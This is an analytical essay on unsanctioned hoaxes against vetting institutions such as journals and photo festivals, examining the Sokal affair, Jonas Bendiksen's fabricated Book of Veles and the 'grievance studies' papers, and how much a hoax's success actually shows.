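# Unsanctioned hoaxes against vetting institutions: what they prove and whether they are justified

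## Vetting institutions and what makes a test of one a hoax

People rely on vetting institutions to check work, claims or products before accepting them. These institutions include scientific journals, festival juries, product certifiers and the evaluators who test new AI models for dangerous abilities. Occasionally someone tries to show that the checks fail by getting something false past them and then revealing the trick. In the best-known case, the physicist Alan Sokal published a deliberately nonsensical article in the cultural studies journal *Social Text* in 1996. Some people take such a trick as proof that the institution is worthless, and others see only a lie. To decide between these views, we need to know what the institution undertook to check, because no institution checks everything.

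### What the checkers check, and what they take on trust

A researcher sends a paper to a journal, where an editor either rejects it at once or passes it to a few specialists, called referees or peer reviewers, who are usually unpaid. They judge whether the methods suit the question, whether the conclusions follow and whether the author knows the earlier work. They seldom test whether the data are real. The historian Melinda Baldwin, interviewed in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fraud and Peer Review* (2022), thinks peer review "is not set up to detect fraud" because referees begin by assuming that authors describe their work truthfully. One of her examples is a paper by Michael LaCour and Donald Green that passed review at *Science*. Its problems were discovered only when a graduate student tried to repeat the survey methods.

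Several editors and research integrity staff who commented on the interview disagreed. They had seen referees catch manipulated images and references to papers that did not exist, and they pointed out that journals handle such catches in confidence, while failures become public. The objection is fair, and it means nobody knows what share of invented papers referees stop. Even so, looking for fabrication is not part of a referee's ordinary task. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that advises journals, says peer review depends largely on trust. COPE's *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017) advise referees to ask at the outset whether the journal expects them to review the raw data, and to take any suspicion to the editor rather than investigate it alone.

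How much false data this trust lets through depends on what the journal asks to see. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 clinical trials submitted to the journal, where he was an editor. When he had the spreadsheet with a row for each patient, he found false data in 67 of 153 trials, or 44%. When he had only the manuscript and its supporting documents, he found false data in 6 of 373, or 2%. The gap overstates how much the spreadsheets helped, since at first he requested them only for trials that already looked suspicious. A better comparison is before and after spring 2019, when the journal began to request spreadsheets routinely from authors in the countries that submitted most. The share of all submitted trials in which he found false data rose from 4% to 29%. "False" was his own judgement and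 covered miscalculation as well as invention, but the submissions themselves seem unlikely to have got that much worse in so short a time.

Spreadsheets of patient data do not always reveal fabrication either. In one trial Carlisle noticed the repeated runs of numbers only at the fourth revision, and the authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that invented patient data can also be plausible enough to slip past automated screening. Still, asking for data takes little effort. Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, found that when the same journal requested patient data for 68 trials it had sent to referees, 59 teams supplied them. Six teams reported mistakes of their own with no other prompting. How much a journal takes on trust therefore depends partly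 on how much work it chooses to do.

Photojournalism festivals make the same kind of decision. Visa pour l'Image, an annual festival in Perpignan, France, selects reports for exhibitions and evening screenings. Under its rules (*Submit your work*), photographers send 50 to 150 JPG pictures with captions, dates and places, and the organisers may ask for the RAW files, the unprocessed data from the camera, if they have doubts. They judge the pictures and the story, and unless something looks odd they trust that the people shown exist. Yet Jean-François Leroy (2025), then the festival's director, promised its audience "nuanced and verified information".

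Vetting here relies heavily on reputation. A note from IRIS (2025), a French research institute, describes a tacit agreement in the magazine press that pictures are honest and that a photographer caught faking them loses their career. In 2021 the festival screened a fabricated report by Jonas Bendiksen, a member of the photographers' agency Magnum. According to JBH Reports, Leroy then asked publicly whether the festival's friendship with Bendiksen and trust in him could explain how he had duped them.

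Other organisers rely less on entrants' honesty. World Press Photo's *Verification process* for its 2026 contest requires every entrant who reaches the later rounds to submit original camera files or face elimination. Two independent analysts compare the files with the entries, and once the jury has chosen the winners, an outside team checks names, places and dates. The organisers do this because, according to their *Why manipulation matters*, a jury can hardly tell by looking whether someone has altered a picture.

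Product certification looks more reliable because a certifier can test the product itself. It usually tests samples against a published standard, reads the design documents and audits the factory, but it trusts that the samples are typical and that the factory will keep making the same product after the audit. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse exploited that trust by filling breast implants with industrial silicone while it held a European certificate from the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, whose work centred on the company's documents and quality system. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants themselves unless it had evidence that something was wrong.

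What a hoax can prove depends on whether it tests something referees are supposed to judge. Referees take data on trust, so a journal's acceptance of a sound argument based on invented data should surprise nobody who knows how refereeing works. Accepting an argument that makes no sense is much more embarrassing, because that is what referees are there to catch.

### Hoax, fraud and their neighbours

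In everyday use, "hoax" covers anything from a prank to a swindle. Reilly (2021), in *Airing Grievances*, a study of hoaxes on academic journals, describes two phases of successful hoaxes: an entrapment, in which a journal accepts and publishes the piece, and a reveal, in which the author explains the trick and the reasons for it. The planned reveal is what matters for a definition, so from here on "hoax" means a deception of a vetting institution that its author means to reveal in order to show something about the institution. A single made-up clinical trial, in which nettle tea cures migraine, is enough to show how a hoax differs from similar acts.

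| Kind | Invented example | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Hoax | A chemist sends the made-up trial to a journal, leaves a dated statement of her purpose with a notary, and tells the editor a month after acceptance. | She means to reveal it, to show something about the journal. |
| Fraud | A lecturer sends in the same trial because he needs one more publication for promotion. | He means to keep it hidden, for gain. |
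| Satire | A humour magazine prints the trial, with a control group that drank only regret. | The writer expects readers to see the joke, and nobody is vetting it. |
| Undercover news report | A reporter takes a job in the journal's office under a false name and writes about editors who accept papers unread. | She hides who she is, but gives the journal nothing false to check. |
| Permitted covert test | The journal's publisher hires an outsider to send in the trial and warns neither the editors nor the referees. | The people who check do not know, but their institution approved. |

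The boundaries are blurred in places. A reporter who submits a made-up trial herself, to see whether the journal will accept it, is both carrying out a hoax and reporting on it, even if being a journalist may help her justify it.

An editor cannot tell a hoax from a fraud by reading the manuscript, because the lies are the same and only the author's plan differs. Rules on research misconduct tend to be based on the act. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* quotes the US Office of Research Integrity's definition of misconduct as "fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism" in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research. The definition excludes honest error and differences of opinion, but it makes no exception for an author who plans to confess. A hoaxer who invents data may therefore commit misconduct under the rules without committing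 fraud in the sense used here.

### When someone caught cheating calls it a test

Suppose the lecturer's dean discovers that nobody ever drank the nettle tea, and the lecturer replies that he was only testing the journal. The definition depends on what he intended when he submitted the paper, and his word is almost no evidence of that, because any fraudster could say the same. He needs evidence from before the discovery. A dated statement held by someone else would do, or a date already set for announcing the hoax. It would also help if he had left the paper off his application for promotion. An honest hoaxer who kept no such record may be misjudged, but making one takes almost no effort, so it seems fair to put the burden on the hoaxer. A lecturer who planned to confess only if caught, and otherwise to enjoy the publication, is still a fraudster.

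Other people have caught real hoaxers before they confessed. The blogger Benjamin Chesterton noticed that a social media avatar matched a person in Bendiksen's book, the source of the screened pictures, according to Vision Slightly Blurred's *How Magnum Photos' Jonas Bendiksen Nearly Fooled the Entire Industry*. But Bendiksen had already refused to sell the pictures to the mainstream press. He had also bought a fake Facebook account and used it to denounce his own work on 2 September, the day after the screening, according to JBH Reports. When he later used bots to attack himself, his colleagues rushed to his defence, Coda Story reports. Paying for an account to accuse himself suggests that he wanted the deception to be discovered.

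The evidence that the hoaxers always meant to reveal the deception is more mixed for Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian, who sent twenty made-up papers to journals in gender studies and neighbouring fields and went public in October 2018. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter found them out first. Reilly observes that she did not expose them at once, which left them time to prepare an essay, a press release and a documentary. Material made in that interval is poor evidence of their original purpose. The year's funding they had received from anonymous backers for the project is better evidence, and few of their critics doubted that they had always meant to tell. Being exposed early did not turn either deception into a fraud.

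### Who could have agreed

A hoax is unsanctioned if neither the institution tested nor any authority entitled to test it has agreed to it. The hoaxer could have asked four parties, and agreement from one does not replace agreement from the others.

The institution itself is the obvious party to ask for consent. A publisher can agree to a test of its own journal, and a festival's board to a test of its own selection. It is much less clear whether a publisher can also agree on behalf of its referees, since most of them are volunteers who work for somebody else. There is a case for asking the referees too, because they will spend evenings on a worthless manuscript. A referee can agree to receive an occasional fake without knowing which manuscript it will be, so asking need not ruin the test.

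An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. It weighs the risks to the people deceived, and may allow the deception if the researchers debrief them, which means telling them afterwards what was done and why. The board has authority over the researcher but cannot authorize a test of a journal. A study that an ethics board has approved but the journal doesn't know about is therefore still unsanctioned in the sense used here, although it has a safeguard that most hoaxes lack. By contrast, a regulator with legal power over certifiers can send one a faulty product without asking, as governments do when they test their own checkpoints and programmes, and the certifier's refusal would matter little.

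Critics of the 2018 hoax made separate complaints that correspond to different parties on this list. Some objected that the authors had called their project ethnography, a form of research on people, but had not sought ethics approval. The biologist Carl Bergstrom, quoted by Reilly, objected on behalf of "dozens of unconsenting peer reviewers". Approval from an ethics board could have answered the first complaint without answering the second. "Unsanctioned" describes only who did not agree to a hoax, and whether the missing agreement makes the hoax wrong needs a separate argument.

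### What the result shows, and whether the deception was permissible

Any hoax raises the questions of what its result shows about the institution and whether the author was entitled to deceive people to get it.

Much of the first question depends on two ideas. One is the false acceptance rate, the share of bad submissions that a vetting institution accepts. If a journal receives forty made-up papers and accepts ten, the rate is 25%. A single successful hoax shows that the rate is above zero, which nobody doubted, but gives hardly any idea whether it is 2% or 60%.

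Even a well-measured rate is hard to interpret without a comparison group, a second set of submissions or institutions treated the same way except in the one respect under study. Suppose the journal also accepts 25% of genuine papers. Then its referees cannot tell the made-up papers from the real ones. If it accepts 70% of genuine papers, they are filtering, though not very well. To show that one academic field is unusually gullible, a hoaxer needs to send equally bad papers to journals in another field as well. Otherwise, the result fits just as well with all journals being equally easy to fool.

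Whether a hoax is permissible depends partly on these matters of design. The usual defence is that people needed to learn something and that deception was the way to find it out. That defence fails if the test could not have shown what its author says it showed, even if it gets wide publicity. It has to rest on the design, because a lucky result does not make a badly planned deception reasonable after the fact. But good design does not answer every objection. A well-designed test takes up as much of referees' time as a bad one, and someone who holds that lying to colleagues is wrong in itself will still object however large the sample is.

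Making a hoax prove more can also make it harder to justify. Adding forty genuine papers by willing authors deceives nobody, but a claim that one field is especially gullible requires adding forty fakes in a second field, which doubles the number of editors and referees deceived.

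## Single hoaxes: the Sokal paper and The Book of Veles

The simplest way to test a vetting institution is to send it one fake. Alan Sokal did this to a journal in the 1990s, Jonas Bendiksen did it to a photography festival in 2021, and both fakes were accepted. The two hoaxes prove quite different things, because a reader who knew some physics could see what was wrong with Sokal's article from the text alone, while hardly anyone could have told from Bendiksen's pictures that the people in them did not exist.

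### The Sokal paper

Sokal, a physicist at New York University, thought that standards of argument had slipped in parts of the American humanities. He objected particularly to scholars who wrote as if there were no real world for science to discover, and as a leftist himself, he thought they were weakening the left's case. He later explained in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that he wanted to find out whether a leading journal would publish an article full of nonsense if it sounded good and flattered the editors' beliefs.

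Sokal submitted the article, "Transgressing the Boundaries: Toward a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity", in late 1994. In it he claimed that quantum gravity, a speculative theory of space and time at scales far smaller than an atom, supported progressive politics. He began by quoting philosophical remarks by the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Niels Bohr, and declared without argument that quantum physics agreed with postmodern philosophy. He then used plays on words to link fashionable theorists to unrelated mathematics. He ended by announcing that physics had abolished objective reality and that science should take its direction from political strategy.

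Many of the errors were elementary. Under the axiom of equality in set theory, two sets are identical if and only if they have the same elements. Sokal traced this axiom to nineteenth-century liberalism, as though it concerned equality between people. But he invented none of his sources, and the silliest passages about mathematics and physics were quotations from well-known French and American intellectuals, whom he praised. He also mentioned Stanley Aronowitz, one of the journal's founders, nineteen times.

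*Social Text*, which started in the 1970s as a magazine of the political left, had no outside referees. A collective of editors chose what to print. The co-editor Andrew Ross described what happened in a reply forwarded to a mailing list (Windward, 1996, *Re: Sokal article*). The editors, who did not know Sokal, found his article "a little hokey" and took it for a scientist's sincere attempt to find support in philosophy. They asked him to cut much of the speculation and most of the footnotes, and he resisted. The article went unpublished for some months, until they planned a special issue on the "Science Wars", a quarrel between scientists and scholars in the humanities over the authority of science. A physicist's contribution suited that issue, so they printed it without showing it to another physicist.

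The other co-editor, Bruce Robbins, remembers less reluctance. In *Belittled Magazine*, an essay written almost thirty years later, he recalls that the article got only four readings, all favourable, and that Aronowitz pushed hardest for it.

The special issue came out in spring 1996. Three weeks later Sokal announced the hoax in *Lingua Franca*, a magazine about academic life, and the *New York Times* reported it on its front page. The editors of *Social Text* won that year's Ig Nobel Prize for Literature, a satirical award, for publishing research that they could not understand (Physics Today, 2017).

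Ross first argued that the editors had never judged the article's scholarly worth. They had printed it as a curiosity, an example of how a physicist might approach postmodern philosophy, so it hardly mattered whether Sokal meant it. Readers could not have guessed this, since by Sokal's account the journal presented the piece as serious scholarship. Later in 1996 Ross conceded in *Times Higher Education* that publishing it had been a mistake, but complained of "grossly inflated claims" about what the mistake proved. Robbins (1996) gave the frankest explanation in *Reality and Social Text*, writing that the editors had been "overeager to welcome" someone they took for an ally with scientific credentials, which is close to what Sokal had set out to test.

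Some critics thought the deception spoiled the result. The literary scholar Stanley Fish argued in the *New York Times* that research depends on trust between colleagues, and that Sokal had abused it. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel gave what seems the right reply in a letter in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996). They wrote that this trust covers reports of experiments, and Sokal reported none. He offered an argument, and anyone who read it could judge how good it was.

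Still, the argument has to be bad, and the author's disbelief does not make it bad. In *Sokal's Hoax*, the physicist Steven Weinberg (1996) imagined a labour union's economist who sends the conservative magazine *National Review* arguments against raising the minimum wage that he thinks are false. If the magazine prints them, that proves little, because the arguments may still be sound. The editors of *Social Text* could not use this defence, because Sokal's argument was nonsense.

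Sokal first drew a broad conclusion, writing in *Lingua Franca* that his "admittedly uncontrolled" experiment showed at least that some fashionable parts of the American academic left were getting intellectually lazy. A year later, in *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove*, Sokal (1997) was much more cautious and wrote that "not much can be deduced" from publication alone. He now thought it proved only that the editors of one "rather marginal" journal had neglected their duty by printing an article on quantum physics that they could not understand, and not that cultural studies was nonsense or that its standards were generally low. He was nearly sure that the parody would have failed at a mainstream sociology of science journal, and said he had chosen *Social Text* for political reasons.

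By then he was resting his wider case on the quotations inside the parody. That is a better argument, but it doesn't depend on the editors' lapse. He could have collected the same quotations in an ordinary critical essay, though the hoax brought them an audience. Sokal wrote a longer explanation, an "Afterword", and offered it to *Social Text*. He says in *Papers by Alan Sokal on the "Social Text Affair"* that the editors rejected it for not meeting their intellectual standards. Robbins says that he alone wanted to print it, and that he lost the debate after two three-hour meetings.

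### The Book of Veles

During the 2016 American election, young people in Veles, a town in North Macedonia, ran hundreds of websites that published invented political news for money. Bendiksen, a Norwegian photographer, made *The Book of Veles*, a book of pictures that appeared to document them. In an interview with Chan, also titled *The Book of Veles*, on the website of his agency Magnum, he said he wanted to know whether photographers and editors would recognise computer-generated photojournalism.

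Bendiksen went to Veles twice and photographed empty rooms, offices and park benches, recording the light in each place with a 360-degree camera. He converted the photographs into three-dimensional scenes, then bought digital models of people, reshaped and dressed them, and posed them in the scenes under matching light. He also added bears, because the old Slavic god Veles was supposed to take the form of one. For the text, he further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English-language press articles about the town. He used it to generate all the quotations from the supposed fake news producers and the book's 5,000-word essay, which he only cut and rearranged.

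The book came out in April 2021. Bendiksen expected someone to challenge it within weeks, but no one did, and his colleagues at Magnum noticed nothing. He then sent the pictures and a full copy of the book to Visa pour l'Image, which offered him an evening screening on 1 September. Nobody in the audience questioned what they saw.

Even then Bendiksen had trouble getting caught. His fake Facebook account had cost him about $40, and within weeks it had more than 600 friends in the photography world. He used it to accuse himself of paying the people in his pictures, hoping that others would look at the pictures more closely. When they defended the payments instead, he repeated the accusation from a new Twitter account. The blogger Benjamin Chesterton recognised that account's profile picture. Magnum published Bendiksen's confession on its website on 17 September.

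Leroy, the festival's director, suggested on Facebook that friendship and trust might explain the lapse, and called Bendiksen's tactics "questionable", according to JBH Reports. The explanation is plausible, since the organisers had little reason to ask an established Magnum photographer for his original camera files. The Washington Post's *Fake news in Veles, North Macedonia* observed that Bendiksen's reputation rested on the sense that his work was anchored in reality. An unknown photographer with the same pictures might have faced harder questions, but nobody tested this.

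If Leroy was right, the screening showed that the festival had little protection against a trusted photographer who decided to cheat. In 2021 that was perhaps a reasonable risk, since Bendiksen spent about a year at his computer making the pictures and few photographers would have gone to that trouble. He told Magnum that a successful screening meant the whole industry was quite vulnerable, which is too much to conclude from one festival and one famous photographer. The evidence better supports what he told JBH Reports, that the context in which people see a picture now matters more than the picture.

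The following year the project won the open format category for Europe in the World Press Photo contest, this time with the jury aware that it was a forgery. World Press Photo's *The Book of Veles* (2022) describes the work as a forgery and explains how Bendiksen made it. Leroy continued to denounce fabricated images until he died in August 2026, according to the French Ministry of Culture.

### What one acceptance shows

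The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a success like these should count against the institution. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sound journal accepts a bad paper 10% of the time and a lax journal accepts one 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 60% divided by 10%, meaning that an acceptance is six times as probable from a lax journal as from a sound one.

If a reader thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance the journal was lax, the odds were 1 to 4. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 6 gives 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%. So one acceptance can reasonably change someone's mind about one journal, although there is still a 40% chance that the journal is sound and made an uncharacteristic mistake.

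The ratio depends heavily on the fake. If a sound journal would print something as absurd as Sokal's article only 1% of the time, the ratio is 60 and the reader's belief rises to about 94%. A careful festival that trusted known photographers would probably have shown Bendiksen's pictures almost as often as a careless one, so their ratio is not far above 1. The screening revealed a gap in the festival's checks, but it is weak evidence that the organisers did their usual job badly.

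The number of attempts also matters. Suppose the hoaxer sent the paper to ten journals and announced only that one had accepted it. For simplicity, suppose also that the journals are either all sound or all lax. If they are lax, at least one acceptance is practically certain. If they are sound, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one acceptance is about 65%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, and the reader's belief that the journals are lax rises from 20% to only about 28%.

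If the hoaxer had also reported the nine refusals, the reader would have become more confident, not less, that the journals were sound. One acceptance in ten is what sound journals would produce on average, and it would be very unlikely from lax ones.

| What the reader hears | Chance of this if sound | Chance of this if lax | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the journals are lax, starting from 20% |
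|---|---|---|---|---|
| One journal tried, and it accepted | 10% | 60% | 6 | 60% |
| One journal tried, and it refused | 90% | 40% | 0.44 | 10% |
| A success, with ten tries and the refusals kept quiet | 65% | over 99.9% | 1.5 | 28% |
| Ten journals tried, one accepted and nine refused | 39% | 0.16% | 0.004 | 0.1% |

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the ten journals are alike. If each journal sets its own standards, the nine refusals are no evidence about the journal that accepted, and the reader should still think it 60% likely to be lax. But hiding the refusals misleads people about the group.

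For the same reason, we can't apply either the 60% or the 28% to a whole field. The 60% is a belief about one journal, and the 28% is a belief about ten journals that we assumed to be alike, whereas a real field contains good and bad journals in unknown proportions. Suppose that 10% of journals are lax in a healthy field and 50% in an unhealthy one. A journal picked at random would accept the fake 15% of the time in the healthy field and 35% of the time in the unhealthy one. An acceptance is therefore about 2.3 times as likely in the unhealthy field, and it would raise a reader's suspicion that the field was unhealthy from 20% to about 37%.

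But hoaxers do not usually pick at random. If a hoaxer looks for the laxest journal, and both kinds of field contain at least one lax journal, the chance of acceptance is 60% either way. The ratio is then 1, so the reader learns nothing about the field. Sokal picked a journal without referees whose politics he knew how to flatter, so he was right to be cautious later about what his hoax showed about cultural studies.

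### The hoaxes that fail

In November 2017 the *Washington Post* published a woman's allegation that Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for Senate in Alabama, had initiated a sexual encounter with her when she was 14. Moore denied doing anything improper. The next morning another woman, who later gave her name as Jaime Phillips, emailed one of the reporters. Over two weeks she told the paper that Moore had made her pregnant in 1992, when she was 15, and had talked her into an abortion.

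The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Woman approached Washington Post with false tale about Roy Moore* (2017), a reprint of the *Post*'s own report, describes the newspaper's checks in order. The reporter asked Phillips for documents to support her story. Phillips said she had lived in Alabama only for a summer as a teenager, but her mobile phone had an Alabama area code. The mortgage company where she claimed to work had no employee of that name. Then a researcher found an online appeal in which a Jaime Phillips asked for money to move to New York and join "the conservative media movement". One donor had the same name as Phillips's daughter. A second reporter confronted her with the appeal while colleagues filmed, and she soon left. The following Monday, reporters saw her walk into the offices of Project Veritas, an activist group that uses false identities and hidden cameras against news organisations.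 The *Post* reported on the attempted deception and never ran her story about Moore.

This seems to count as a hoax in the sense used here. Martin Baron, the paper's executive editor, said the group clearly meant to publicise the conversation if the reporters fell for it, though its founder, James O'Keefe, declined to answer questions. It is less clear what O'Keefe was testing. Phillips repeatedly pressed the reporters to say that her story would cost Moore the election, and MPR News' *Journalists turn the tables on undercover sting attempt* (2017) interpreted the aim as trapping them into giving their opinions of Moore. That would have been a test of bias more than of fact-checking.

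The law professor Michael Dorf argued in *The Four Lies and a Truth* (2017) that a successful hoax would have proved little, since determined liars sometimes deceive careful reporters. He added that it would not have cast doubt on Moore's other accusers, because Phillips was lying on instructions and there was no reason to think that they were. Both points are convincing, but he goes further than the evidence when he says that catching Phillips indicates that the paper's earlier reporting on Moore was accurate. On the invented figures above, one refusal lowers the suspicion of laxity from 20% to 10%. That is some evidence of care, but Phillips had made the test easy by leaving an appeal under her own name on the internet, and a fairly careless newspaper might have found it too.

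The public knows about this failure because the target was unusual. The *Post* worked out that the story was a plant, could trace it to an organisation, and could publish what it found. MPR News predicted that O'Keefe would probably not reveal what had happened, and according to Dorf he put out a misleadingly edited video that accused the *Post* of something else. A journal editor who rejects a fake manuscript usually takes it for one more bad paper and has nothing to report. The hoaxer knows it was a hoax, but a rejection is not much news. So most failures go unreported, and nearly all the famous hoaxes are successes. No one can work out from them how often vetting institutions are fooled, because nobody knows how many attempts there were.

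A hoaxer can fix this problem fairly easily by giving a third party a dated list of every target before sending anything, then publishing all the results at the end. The dated statement that separates a hoaxer from a fraudster could easily include this list. William Epstein counted refusals as part of his result when he sent a fake paper to social work journals in the 1980s, and James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose reported what happened to all twenty papers in their 2018 hoax on gender studies journals.

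## Series of false submissions with no comparison group

A hoaxer who sends out many fakes can report how often they get through, which a single hoax cannot show. Three famous projects did this. In 2017 and 2018, Lindsay, Boghossian and Pluckrose sent out the twenty papers of their "grievance studies" project. In 2013, a journalist sent a flawed cancer study to 304 science journals. In a 1973 paper, the psychologist David Rosenhan reported sending healthy people to psychiatric hospitals with an invented symptom. Each time, enough fakes succeeded to make headlines. But none of the projects tested how the same institutions treated genuine cases, so the success rates alone don't show how well the institutions distinguished fake cases from real ones.

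### Twenty papers in gender studies and neighbouring fields

The twenty papers grew out of a hoax that showed only that an author who pays can get almost anything published. In 2017 James Lindsay, a mathematician, and Peter Boghossian, a philosopher at Portland State University in Oregon, published a paper meant to embarrass gender studies. "The Conceptual Penis as a Social Construct" blamed climate change partly on the idea of the penis. According to Lagerspetz (2020), a sociologist who went through the records of their later project, a gender studies journal rejected the paper, and it came out in a weak general journal that charged a fee.

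Lindsay and Boghossian accepted much of this criticism and planned a larger project with the writer Helen Pluckrose. They describe it in a long report in Areo, the online magazine she edited. They would aim for well-ranked, peer-reviewed journals and never pay to publish. If an editor or referee asked whether a paper was a hoax, they would admit it.

The hoaxers first tested whether respected journals in these fields would publish an obvious hoax. Within a few months it was clear that they would not. Editors rejected the early attempts without sending them to referees, and the hoaxers admitted they had been wrong to expect anything else. Most of the later publicity left this result out, although it counts in the journals' favour.

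The authors then asked what the journals *would* publish. They started each paper from a conclusion they thought absurd or unethical, then read the field's literature and cited real work to support it. They wrote twenty papers in ten months, until a *Wall Street Journal* reporter's enquiries forced them to stop. By then journals had accepted seven, of which four had appeared online, and the authors had given up on six. They described the other seven as "still in play", but only three of these were with a journal. The other four had come back with a rejection or a request for changes, and the authors had no time to resubmit them.

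The best known is the "dog park" paper, which *Gender, Place and Culture* published in 2018. Its invented author, Helen Wilson, claimed to have spent nearly 1,000 hours watching dogs mate in Portland parks and to have inspected the genitals of just under 10,000 dogs while asking the owners about their own sexuality. She concluded that dog parks condone rape and that men could learn something from the way people train dogs. One referee called the paper "incredibly innovative, rich in analysis, and extremely well-written". The editor chose it as one of twelve lead articles to mark the journal's 25th anniversary.

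The social work journal *Affilia* accepted a paper on feminist solidarity that the authors had based on a chapter of Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. One referee found its treatment of rival kinds of feminism "well grounded". *Feminist Theory* had already rejected the paper on the advice of a referee who was "extremely sympathetic to this article's argument and its political positioning". That rejection is hard to reconcile with the authors' claim that almost anything will pass if it flatters the field's politics and cites the right literature.

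The *Journal of Poetry Therapy* accepted, without asking for changes, a rambling monologue in the voice of a divorced feminist. Lindsay had written it in under six hours with the help of a teenage poetry generator. Lagerspetz points out that it was a literary text that had no peer review, so what looks like the worst lapse is little evidence about refereeing.

In most cases the journals did not accept the manuscripts as first submitted. Lagerspetz counted 37 referees' reports on eleven manuscripts. The reports averaged 1,037 words and together made 97 suggestions for further reading. One paper received six reports, and a referee praised its author for taking the comments so seriously. In Lagerspetz's view, the project ended up testing whether three educated outsiders could learn from referees how to write an acceptable paper in a neighbouring field.

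In the hoax paper on pornography, four men supposedly watched 2,328 hours of pornography in a year and took a psychological test before and after each session. The hoaxers wanted to see whether a journal would let a political interpretation override ambiguous statistics. A referee told them to cut the statistics because they made no sense for four people, so they largely dropped that part of the plan and sent in a new draft. They still listed the journal's invitation to resubmit as an encouraging result, even though the referee had removed the flaw they were trying to get published.

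The hoaxers see the referees' reports as their best evidence, and say that referees often pushed them to be more biased. There is some support for this, since a referee for another paper suggested the word "transhysteria", which they adopted. But they chose which comments to quote in their report, and Lagerspetz notes that their public archive holds only the last version of each manuscript. Readers can see what referees asked for, but without the earlier drafts they cannot tell whether the papers got better or worse.

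### How often the papers got through

The authors reported their results by paper. Seven acceptances out of twenty is 35%, but this counts every unfinished paper as a failure. Leaving those out gives seven out of thirteen, or 54%. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from roughly 29% to 77%. Even that range is too precise, because the calculation assumes thirteen independent trials, but the authors learned from each rejection. Leaving out the unfinished papers also makes the rate look too high, since journals had just rejected two of them.

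Counting submissions instead of papers makes the journals look more careful. In the correspondence the authors published, Lagerspetz found 28 submissions and 21 final decisions, two-thirds of which were rejections. About a week after the hoax became public, Lindsay wrote on Twitter that the authors had made 48 submissions. According to Lagerspetz, the extra submissions seem to come from the early phase, which the published correspondence leaves out. The sociologist al-Gharbi (2018) calculated a 23% success rate from Lindsay's figure, but he counted four invitations to revise and resubmit as successes. Acceptances alone come to about 15%.

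| What counts as one try | Successes | Tries | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper, if all unfinished papers fail | 7 | 20 | 35% |
| A paper, leaving out the unfinished ones | 7 | 13 | 54% |
| A paper, on the authors' forecast of final results | 10 to 12 | 20 | 50% to 60% |
| A final decision in the published correspondence | 7 | 21 | 33% |
| A submission in the published correspondence | 7 | 28 | 25% |
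| A submission, on Lindsay's later figure | 7 | 48 | 15% |
| The same, with four requests for revision as successes | 11 | 48 | 23% |
| A journal that received at least one paper | 7 | 29 | 24% |

The 35% rate per paper and the 15% rate per submission describe the same events. The hoaxers submitted each paper an average of 2.4 times. If each submission has a 15% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 2.4 succeeds is 1 − 0.85^2.4, or about 32%. If they had sent every paper to six journals, the same 15% would have produced a success rate of about 62% per paper. The rate per paper therefore depends heavily on how many times the hoaxer submits each one. The fairest denominator for the journals' false acceptance rate is the number of submissions that reached a decision, including those from the early phase. Nobody has published that number, but it is below 48 because some submissions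 were still waiting, so the rate is probably somewhat above 15%.

Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing what happens to sincere papers. Al-Gharbi thinks that sincere papers on the same themes would have done better, and that many get rejected even though they share the editors' politics and cite the expected authors. That is plausible, but he had no data on it either. Andy Ngo (2018) asked Lindsay about the missing control group in an interview, *Writers Behind 'Grievance Studies Scandal' Address Criticisms*. Lindsay replied that the hoaxers were "not doing a comparative study" and that their rejected papers served the purpose of one. But rejected fakes only help to show which fakes fail, not how referees treat honest work.

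The authors also compare fields in their conclusions. They write in their report that peer review works extremely well in most fields, and Lindsay told Ngo that he saw no systematic error in mathematics. They may be right, but they sent no fake papers to journals in those fields.

The closest thing to a comparison arose by accident. The sociologist Gabriel Rossman, whom al-Gharbi quotes, found that sociology journals had rejected all six of the papers they received, while gender and cultural studies journals had accepted or asked for revisions to 11 of 15. If both groups were equally easy to fool, a split this extreme would happen by chance less than once in 200 times. The difference is therefore probably real, but its cause isn't clear. The two groups received different papers, and al-Gharbi suggests that the hoaxers knew less about sociology, where journals favour quantitative work. The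 result does not support the hoaxers' decision to include sociology in their list of corrupted fields.

### Whether the papers deserved rejection

All these rates depend on the assumption that each acceptance was a mistake. Geoff Cole, a cognitive scientist at the University of Essex, denies that we know this. *Why the "Hoax" Paper of Baldwin (2018) Should Be Reinstated* (Cole, 2020) discusses a paper in the journal *Fat Studies* that proposed a non-competitive version of bodybuilding in which fat people would display their bodies. Cole found little in it that was ludicrous. In his view, the quality of an argument doesn't depend on what its author privately thought of it, and a paper just like the others in its field is simply one more paper in that field.

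Weinberg raised the same difficulty about insincere articles on the minimum wage. Sokal could point to sentences that any physicist would recognise as nonsense, but some people like the idea of "fat bodybuilding" and others find it silly. Cole (2021) argues in *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time* that the hoaxers should have checked whether other people found their ideas absurd before using them. He and a colleague gave 400 adults a one-sentence summary of the bodybuilding paper. Only 9.8% called it ludicrous, and most agreed with it.

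The survey is weaker evidence than Cole suggests. Agreeing that society should be kinder to fat bodies does not mean endorsing the paper's reasoning, which is what a referee is there to judge. The paper also claimed that fat bodybuilding is already a sport, which Cole concedes is a weak point. Still, he is right that the hoaxers relied entirely on their own judgment of what was ridiculous. They could have asked scholars from several fields to rate the papers without knowing who wrote them.

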